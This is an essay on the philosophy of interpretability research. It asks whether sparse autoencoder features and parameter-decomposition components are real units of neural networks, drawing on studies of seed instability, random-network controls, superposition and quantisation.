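Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, whose users choose how many elements the dictionary has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows why this number matters, using the example of a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six elements can have one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. With nine elements, the dictionary can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one.

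If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and of length one, and the network's state for a blue square is their sum, both dictionaries rebuild that state exactly. The six-element dictionary uses two coefficients of 1, which add up to 2, while the nine-element dictionary uses a single coefficient of √2 (about 1.41), the length of the sum. Training penalises the total size of the coefficients, so it favours the nine combinations if the dictionary is large enough to include them, even if the network always processes colour and shape separately.

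Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, it is complete, and its members don't break down into smaller ones. They looked for such a set using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 elements, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports an experiment that added elements from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured how well the combined dictionary reconstructed the activations. Some elements improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 elements has one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 has nothing like it. Other elements made the reconstruction worse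 because the smaller dictionary already carried the same information in another form. These elements could replace some of the smaller dictionary's elements but could not be used alongside them.

In a larger dictionary, several narrow elements sometimes replace a broad one. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that an element for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three in a larger dictionary. But Leask and colleagues also found elements in large dictionaries that resembled several elements of a small one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

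To see what such elements consist of, they trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 elements. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein direction included science, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right element from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

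The missing elements are the smaller problem, since an incomplete list can still be correct about the elements it includes. Elements that break down into others are a more serious problem, but the network could still have a single vehicle for Einstein. The basic directions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary, and one can write any direction as a sum of others. By the same-treatment rule, the Einstein direction is a unit for the network if later layers respond to it as a whole, and not just to its parts. Comparing reconstructions can't show whether they do. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

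### Training the same autoencoder twice

The features in a dictionary depend on its random starting weights as well as its size, which researchers choose. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion words and word pieces in the same order. Each had 32,768 elements. They differed only in the *seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights.

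Since the elements have no natural order, an algorithm paired them to maximise the average *cosine similarity*. For two directions of length one, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Two autoencoders with 131,000 elements each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

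Even these figures may overstate the agreement. In the example with coloured shapes, the similarity between "blue" and "blue square" is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 could count them as the same feature.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to short strings inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only one of the two autoencoders would have had no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list of the features the model uses.

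The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had found training to be robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the older design, which penalises the size of the coefficients. Most of their autoencoders used TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. They confirmed that the older design gives more overlap between seeds.

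Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 elements, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

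In separate tests, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

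Unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each autoencoder's features lie along different axes within that region, much as networks A and B use different axes for the same states. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation could work. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the shared region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two autoencoders can share a region that large while having little else in common.

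These results weaken the most pessimistic reading of Paulo and Belrose, since the features that depend on the seed seem to matter least individually. Agreement between seeds shows that a method is reliable, but it doesn't show that the stable features are the true ones, because a reliable method can have a consistent bias. All 96 autoencoders had the same size and training objective. If that objective favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", every run will find "blue square".

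Training for longer doesn't remove the instability, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Changing the design helps, usually at some cost in accuracy:

| Design | Active features at a time | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of coefficients | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

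Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly retrained the result. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that TopK autoencoders can reach an average correlation of 0.80 between paired features with suitable design choices.

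Two features can point in similar directions but have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature changes the output in the same way as removing the feature matched to it in another training run. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It remains open whether the two features in a passing pair also stand for the same property. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

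### A network that has learned nothing

Many researchers judge a feature by how well it can be explained. A language model reads passages that activate the feature, writes an explanation, and uses that explanation to predict where else the feature will be active. If accurate predictions showed that the network had learned the feature, features from an untrained network should score badly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights, including some whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

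The control scored close to chance, as expected. But features from the random networks often scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. In the smallest models, features from the trained networks scored clearly higher.

A random network still turns different words into different states, and an autoencoder can pick those states out. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, in every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find learned features in trained networks, and conclude only that a high average score for explanations doesn't prove that the features were learned. Shea's objection to the microfeatural assumption rested on a similar worry about untrained networks.

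Stability across seeds does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, the explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The warning from Heap and colleagues therefore applies less to features that are also stable across seeds.

For trained networks, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values throughout training. When five features were used to predict a property of the text, the partly random autoencoders did only 3–8% worse. If partly random autoencoders can detect a property almost as well as ordinary ones, successful detection is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

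### Are the vehicles real?

Philosophers of neuroscience have a similar dispute about the brain. Frances Egan combines realism about vehicles with a pragmatic view of content, as Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. On her account, a *realisation function* picks out the physical structures that serve as vehicles, and an *interpretation function* maps them to the mathematical function that the system computes. An *intentional gloss* then relates the computation to the outside world. In a network that adds numbers on a dial, the positions on a circle would be vehicles, and adding the angles would be the computation. Interpreting the numbers as hours would be part of the gloss. Egan considers the gloss indispensable to researchers but not part of the theory proper.

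This view would be convenient for interpretability, because researchers could disagree about what features represent and still agree about which features exist. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that vehicle realists haven't justified the assumption that researchers can agree on which features exist. Mace counts Daniel Burnston as another vehicle realist with a pragmatic view of content. Scientists usually accept that something is real when they can detect it at different times, in different laboratories and with different tools. To detect a vehicle repeatedly in this way, they need to know what would count as finding the same one again.

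Neuroscientists can genetically modify an animal so that its active neurons glow green, then look for the same group of neurons later or in another animal. They might count a group as the same if it has the same number of neurons, the same arrangement or the same connections. Requiring all three would be too strict, since connections vary from brain to brain and change within a single brain.

In practice, neuroscientists *coarse-grain* the patterns by averaging over animals, smoothing out the timing of a neuron's electrical pulses, or accepting any active group in the right region. Mace adapts Shea's requirements to describe this practice and thinks it is good science. But a coarse-grained pattern may merge several vehicles or leave out the property that matters, so finding the pattern again doesn't show that the brain uses it. A better tool wouldn't be enough either, because we would already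 have to know which patterns are real vehicles to check that it detects them.

In a later piece, *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace distinguishes two problems with identifying a memory's vehicle. The first is that its boundaries are vague. If a researcher adds one neuron to a group that stores a memory, it is unclear whether this is a better description of the same vehicle or a new vehicle. The second is that there are competing candidates, since the vehicle may be a group of neurons, certain synapses or molecules. Coarse-graining avoids the first problem but doesn't choose between the candidates. Mace takes this as a reason to be pragmatic about vehicles as well as content.

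Both difficulties occur in neural networks. The threshold of 0.7 is a form of coarse-graining, since it treats two directions as the same feature even if they are 45 degrees apart, and neurons, directions and circles are competing candidates. However, Mace describes the indeterminacy as a gap in our knowledge and blames it partly on interventions that change several things in the brain at once. In a network, researchers can record every activation and change them one at a time, yet they still get several lists of features. They often don't know how later layers use a state, but they can find out by intervening. If two lists still fit equally well after that, researchers can't choose between them by measuring more precisely.

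Mace and Roskies also object that Egan can't keep content out of the theory, because neuroscientists use content to find the vehicles. They look for a signal that correlates with, say, the onset of a cue, provisionally treat it as representing the cue, and then revise their view of both. Egan could reply that the way we find something needn't be part of what it is. An old street plan may help us find a buried pipe, but the pipe would be there without the plan. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal language, but think such a theory would ignore an essential part of the science.

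Sparse autoencoders test this objection because they produce candidate features before anyone has assigned content to them. Researchers bring in content later, when they decide which features to study and prefer the ones they can explain. The results for random networks show that this preference is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

### One division, several, or none

One response is to keep looking for a single true division, but into a different kind of unit. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose curved shapes, or *manifolds*, as the basic units. Two autoencoders may divide the same circle of weekdays into different arcs. The researchers recover such shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, although they warn that this is unreliable when features respond to several things.

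Williams and colleagues instead question the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". They favour *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often requires several models for different purposes. On this view, feature splitting need not be a failure, because a coarse division may help with one task and a fine one with another. Williams and colleagues would still judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so not every division would be acceptable.

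A third response treats features as instruments for describing a network. Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that talk of representation helps scientists project the structure of something familiar onto a system they are trying to understand. If we found a computer on a beach, describing its circuits as representing 1s and 0s would help us work out how they affect one another, and we could do this without deciding whether they really represent anything. Richmond calls his account realist, and it still requires the model to match the system's causal structure. Someone who treats features as instruments could accept this and deny only that the network itself determines which features it has.

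The three responses lead to different expectations:

| | Steering a model by changing its features | Monitoring a model through its features | New kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true division | A true feature has a consistent effect wherever the network uses it | The true feature is the best thing to monitor | Success should carry over, because the network uses the same feature |
| Several divisions | The best features for steering may not be the best for monitoring | The right grain depends on what one wants to detect | Success should carry over only if the division still suits the purpose |
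| Features as instruments | Success shows only that this change works | Any feature that detects reliably will do | Researchers have to test each new kind of input |

In the coloured-shapes example, a researcher with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can make the network treat a blue square as red by subtracting "blue" and adding "red". A researcher with nine features, one for each combination, replaces "blue square" with "red square". Both make the same change to the network's state, since (red + square) − (blue + square) = red − blue. Successful steering therefore can't show which division is correct.

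Suppose both researchers want to detect anything blue, and the network receives its first blue star. The activity along "blue" is 1, as it is for every blue shape, so the researcher with six features detects it. The researcher with nine must use "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". If the direction for "star" is perpendicular to the others, the activity along "blue square" is 0.71. A blue square gives 1.41, but a red square also gives 0.71, so any threshold that excludes red squares also excludes the blue star.

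The network's later layers determine which monitor matches it. If they read colour separately, the network will treat the star as blue, and the monitor with nine features will miss this. If they respond only to the nine familiar combinations, the monitor with six will raise a false alarm. The two lists fitted the original shapes equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the star, so the choice between them isn't just a matter of convenience.

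A network may also contain both kinds of later processing. One neuron could depend only on "blue", while another computes ReLU(blue + square − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle or a red square. Each division would then correctly describe one part of the network. This gives pluralists a stronger argument than an appeal to researchers' interests, because the network itself uses its state in two ways.

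Steering experiments give some support to the view that a network constrains the choice of features. Bhalla and colleagues moved states in Llama 3.1 8B gradually from the average state for one concept to the average for a neighbouring one, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the outputs changed smoothly. They argue that changing a single feature is often ineffective because it pushes the state off the curve along which the network's states lie. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, for example, adding Thursday's state to Wednesday's would give a point in the direction midway between them but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. The shape of the network's states explains why some changes work better than others. If features were only instruments, we could record this difference but not explain it.

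The results for monitoring fit instrumentalism better, since partly random autoencoders detected properties almost as well as trained ones. But a monitor that works on familiar texts may fail on new ones, as the monitor with nine features does on the blue star. Researchers who can't tell which division a network uses could build a monitor from each of two possible divisions. If the monitors give conflicting results for a new input, at least one result is wrong, and the researchers can intervene on the network to see how its later layers respond to that input.

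## What only the realisers explain

Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a special science usually can't explain the exceptions to its own laws. For example, a meandering river wears away its outer bank unless someone has built a concrete wall along it, and geology has no vocabulary for concrete walls. His earlier paper "Special Sciences" describes how such exceptions arise. Suppose S₁ normally brings about S₂, and S₁ has three possible realisers. Physical laws lead from the first two to states that realise S₂, but from the third to a state that doesn't. The higher-level law then fails whenever the third realiser is the one present, and only someone who looks at the realisers can see why.

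Fodor regarded such exceptions as normal. But if they are frequent in neural networks, a defender of realisers can argue that features are the wrong units, and that two states should count as the same only if they always lead to the same results. In practice, that would mean classifying states by their activations and weights.

### Directions that overlap

When a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the directions for "French" and "cooking" have length one and are 80 degrees apart. Since cos 80° ≈ 0.174, a neuron that reads along "French" receives 0.174 from an English recipe. This has no effect if the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.5, but three such overlaps add up to 0.52 and activate it when the text isn't French. Overlaps can also be negative. Three properties at 100 degrees to "French" would reduce a real signal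 of 1 to 0.48, and the neuron would not respond to the French text.

The neuron could avoid the overlap with "cooking" by reading along a slightly different direction, perpendicular to "cooking". But if there are more directions than neurons, the network can't do this for every property. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* measures this crowding with a feature's *allocated capacity*, which is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all others. With one other direction of the same length at 80 degrees, the capacity is 1/(1 + 0.17²) = 0.97. With ten such directions, it is 0.77.

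We should expect more errors on texts that have many properties at once. Random directions in a layer of d neurons typically overlap by about 1/√d, so k properties present at strength 1 produce noise of about √(k/d). In a layer of 1,000 neurons, this is 0.14 for 20 properties and 0.22 for 50. A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would then give a false alarm about once in 5,000 inputs with 20 properties and once in 80 with 50. These are rough estimates, and the actual rates will differ because training doesn't choose directions at random.

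In a small enough network, we can work out each error. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that compresses five inputs into two hidden neurons and is trained to reconstruct them. If few inputs are active at a time, training can arrange their directions as a regular pentagon. We label the directions A to E in order around the pentagon and assume each has length one. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. We also assume that each output neuron subtracts 0.31 before applying ReLU, which is just enough to cancel one active neighbour.

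| Active inputs | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Output E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network restores A and B correctly when both are active, but when A and C are active, it outputs only B. This doesn't depend on what A, B and C stand for. If another training run produced a network that represented the same five properties but arranged their directions in the order A, C, B, D, E, that network would restore A and C correctly and output only C when A and B were active.

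Overlap also helps to explain why a network may lose an old ability when it learns a new task. According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, training on the new task can rotate or shrink the direction for a property such as "yellow". If the direction moves towards others in use, its signal becomes harder to separate from theirs, and later layers can't restore the lost capacity. If it moves without losing capacity, later layers may still fail because they read along the old direction. "The network no longer responds to yellow" describes both cases, but retraining the later layers would fix only the second.

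### When the axes matter

Rotating the pentagon wouldn't change the mistakes it causes, because a rotation preserves angles. Rotation matters when a function acts on each neuron separately, so network B, the rotated copy of A, makes mistakes on English if a ReLU follows its hidden layer. We can reorder the neurons of a ReLU layer, or rescale a neuron by a positive number and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate, without changing what the network computes, but most rotations do change it.

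The number of neurons also limits how much a layer can compute. Braun and colleagues trained a network with only 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. If each neuron handled one function, the network would compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network did better by spreading each function over several neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions.

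Inputs that share neurons can cause errors even if they arrive along perpendicular directions. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and helps compute a function of x₁. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron's activation is 1. If both inputs are 1, its activation is 0, and its contribution disappears. To predict which pairs of inputs will interfere in this way, one has to know which neurons they share.

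The training method can also favour particular axes, even in the residual stream, whose arithmetic doesn't single any out. Developers train most language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the gradient is (1, 0), Adam's first step has length 1, in units of the learning rate. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam scales both entries up to 1, which makes the step 1.41 times as long. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reported that a few axes of the residual stream had unusually large activations, and identified Adam as the most likely cause.

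### Rounding

Developers often *quantise* a finished model, rounding its weights, and sometimes its activations, to a small set of values to save memory and time. Eight bits allow about 255 values. If the largest activation in a group is 60, evenly spaced values from −60 to 60 are 0.47 apart, so an activation of 0.2 becomes 0. One large activation can therefore cause many small ones in its group to round to 0.

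Dettmers and colleagues reported this problem in *LLM.int8()* (2022). Models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters had very large activations on a handful of axes, and simple eight-bit rounding damaged their predictions. Setting at most seven of these axes to zero also made the predictions several times worse by a standard measure, whereas zeroing randomly chosen axes had almost no effect.

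Rotating the state, and the weights that read it, can reduce the damage. If the rotation spreads an activation of 60 evenly over 1,024 axes, the activation adds less than 2 to each, and the values we round to can be much closer together. Networks such as A and B, which compute the same thing at full precision, can therefore behave differently after rounding.

Rounding acts like noise on features. Rounding to values 0.47 apart produces a typical error of about 0.14 on each axis, and about the same along any direction of length one if the errors are independent. An error of that size would hardly change a feature at strength 5 but would obscure one at 0.1. Quantisation should therefore affect weak features first, along with any decision that depends on a small difference between strong ones.

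Rounding can change a model's answer even without further quantisation. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The order of the additions had varied with the number of requests the server was processing together.

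### What dictionaries leave over

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's state h only approximately, so h = D(z) + ε, where D(z) is the reconstruction and ε is the error. Explanations in terms of dictionary elements cover D(z) but not ε. In the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the error was between about 11% and 17% of the variance. Even an error of this size can contain information that later layers rely on.

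One way to measure the importance of what D(z) leaves out is to replace the layer's state with D(z) and compare the model's predictions with those of earlier versions of itself from training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a result of this kind for GPT-4. When researchers replaced one layer's state with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million elements, the model did only as well as it had after 10% of its training. If features are meant to explain how GPT-4 predicts text as well as it does, they leave a substantial part of that performance unexplained.

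Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes the gap explicit. The researchers replaced the blocks that contain a language model's ReLU-like neurons with *transcoders*, dictionaries trained to reproduce a block's output from its input. The replacement model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. To study one prompt, they added an error term at each layer and position so that the replacement matched the original exactly. Arrows in their diagrams can lead from an error term to a later feature, but none lead into an error term, because nothing in the diagram explains these errors.

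A larger dictionary may find some of what is missing. Braun and colleagues argue that transcoders will never remove the error completely, partly because they approximate a layer's function by adding up simpler functions of a different form. The remaining error may contain undiscovered features, curved shapes that a dictionary handles badly, or noise that later layers ignore, so it isn't automatically evidence for realisers. We can always describe the error by listing activations, but that doesn't explain what it contributes.

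### Looking for units in the weights

Since 2025, some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by taking apart the weights rather than the activations. In *parameter decomposition*, they write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which should be needed for any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, APD, which estimates how much each component matters to the output and trains the top few to reproduce that output without the others.

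Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method, SPD. It writes each weight matrix W as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each component reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A second network estimates each component's importance g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. SPD multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, so an important component stays fully on, while an unimportant one can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training rewards low importance values but penalises any change in the output.

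Varying the unimportant components separately is a stricter test than removing them all. If the test only removed them, one could invent a component for every training text, give it whatever weights produce the right output for that text, and count all the others as unimportant. This would reproduce the network perfectly on the training texts without revealing how it works. The stricter test leaves the other components partly on, so their effects mix with those of the right component and spoil the output.

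In the pentagon network, SPD recovered the five directions almost exactly, while APD's components were about 10% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a matrix that passes the two-neuron state on unchanged. Larger dictionaries could split this step into ever narrower features, but SPD used only two components for it, the minimum for such a matrix.

The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both divided the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. For the output weights, APD again found about 100 parts, while SPD found one large part that was always in use. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the APD result to a badly chosen setting. They may be right, but researchers still had to argue about what the units were, even in a network whose task they had designed.

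The 2026 paper applies a successor, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD also searches for the combinations of unimportant components that do the most damage, and trains against them. VPD used nearly 10,000 components, about 205 of which were important at any one position in a text. Making more components available hardly changed the number used, whereas transcoders kept filling larger dictionaries.

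The table compares the original model's loss, a measure of prediction error, with the decomposed model's. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was, as a share of the total, when it had the same loss as the decomposed model.

| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
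| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

VPD also leaves something unexplained. The components it counts as unimportant for an input evidently do something together, since removing them all harms the model's predictions more than varying them at random. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 (0 would mean no change). After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so the right combination of "unimportant" components could ruin the output.

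It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix each in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four examples on which a component was active and a fifth taken from another component, on which the first was not necessarily active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For VPD, it succeeded in 37% of cases in GPT-2 Small, 20% in Gemma and 22% in Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing. Their own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only one matrix in each model.

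### Realisers or another kind of role?

Parameter decomposition selects components by what they do, so it doesn't individuate by realisers, even though its components have to add up to the network's actual weights. Suppose we apply it to networks A and B, whose hidden layers differ by a rotation. Their reading weights are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so comparing individual weights would distinguish them. But a decomposition should find one component in each network that reads the direction for French and produces the same output. It would treat the rotation as irrelevant, as the same-treatment rule does when the next layer reads the state directly.

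Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in a network's algorithm rather than as representations of its inputs. They would like their method, APD, to ignore any change to the weights that leaves the algorithm the same. It does not always do so because it measures simplicity layer by layer, so it may treat a step as more complicated just because the network spreads it over two layers. Someone who individuates components by their realisers would not count this as a fault.

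The components in the four-layer model don't follow the boundaries of its parts either. One attention head attends to the previous word more than any other, so researchers would normally call it the "previous-token head". But Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that produces this behaviour across several heads. When they removed the pair's contribution to the attention scores, attention to recent words collapsed in all of those heads. They identified this unit by its effect, and it is larger than a neuron and not confined to one head.

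Cao and colleagues go further and argue that the weights alone don't determine a decomposition. One can write a matrix as a sum in many ways, and only the activations that pass through it show which sum the network uses. If so, features and components depend on each other, because features are the states that components read and write, and a component is one way of turning some features into others. Parameter decomposition thus adds processes to the list of roles but doesn't replace roles with realisers.

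Even a lower-level science might not distinguish networks by their individual weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a mathematical theory of training that would relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. They expect the theory to predict mainly coarse statistics of a network, which many different sets of weights could share.

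### Breakdown, cost and ordinary errors

Someone who starts from roles can accept all these cases and still say that they concern only how a network breaks down and what resources it needs. The ink explains why a map runs in the rain and what it cost to print, but the walker's route depends on the blue line. Likewise, realisers might explain why a network fails after rounding or further training, and how many functions fit into 50 neurons, while vehicles explain its normal operation. Bushnaq and colleagues take a similar view of the circuits that VPD treats as inactive. These circuits do contribute to the output, but the researchers hope that the contribution matters only in extremely rare combinations. Leaving it out would then make the description much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

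The pentagon network makes an error when A and C are active together, even though the input is ordinary and the network is undamaged and running at full precision. So the reply is wrong if it means that a list of the individual vehicles and their contents explains everything that happens in normal operation.

But this error depends on the angles between directions, which are the same in every rotated copy of the network. A defender of roles can include these angles in the description of the vehicles without mentioning any neuron. Interference is therefore a reason not to treat features as separate items on a list, but it doesn't show that we have to individuate them by their realisers.

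Dictionaries commonly leave errors on ordinary text. These are errors in the explanation rather than the network, and better features might remove many of them. Until someone finds such features, defenders of roles can't claim that features already explain normal operation and that only breakdowns need a lower-level explanation.

Rounding affects ordinary use, as the answers about Feynman show. Features might explain why the model gave two continuations almost equal probability, but only the order of the additions explains why eight answers differed from the rest. Both continuations were true, but if a right and a wrong answer were as close in probability, the same cause would occasionally produce a mistake, and no account of the model's vehicles would predict when.

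Shared neurons are the most serious case for the defender of roles. The neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) fails when two ordinary inputs occur together, even if their directions are perpendicular and every calculation is exact. We can predict this failure from the neurons the inputs share, but not from the angles between the inputs. The examples so far come from toy networks, so we don't know from them how many of a language model's everyday mistakes have this cause. To find out, researchers could collect such mistakes and try to predict them from the active features and the angles between them, then add information about shared neurons. If the predictions improve on new texts, the neurons are not conditionally irrelevant to those mistakes, and an explanation that omits them leaves out part of the cause.
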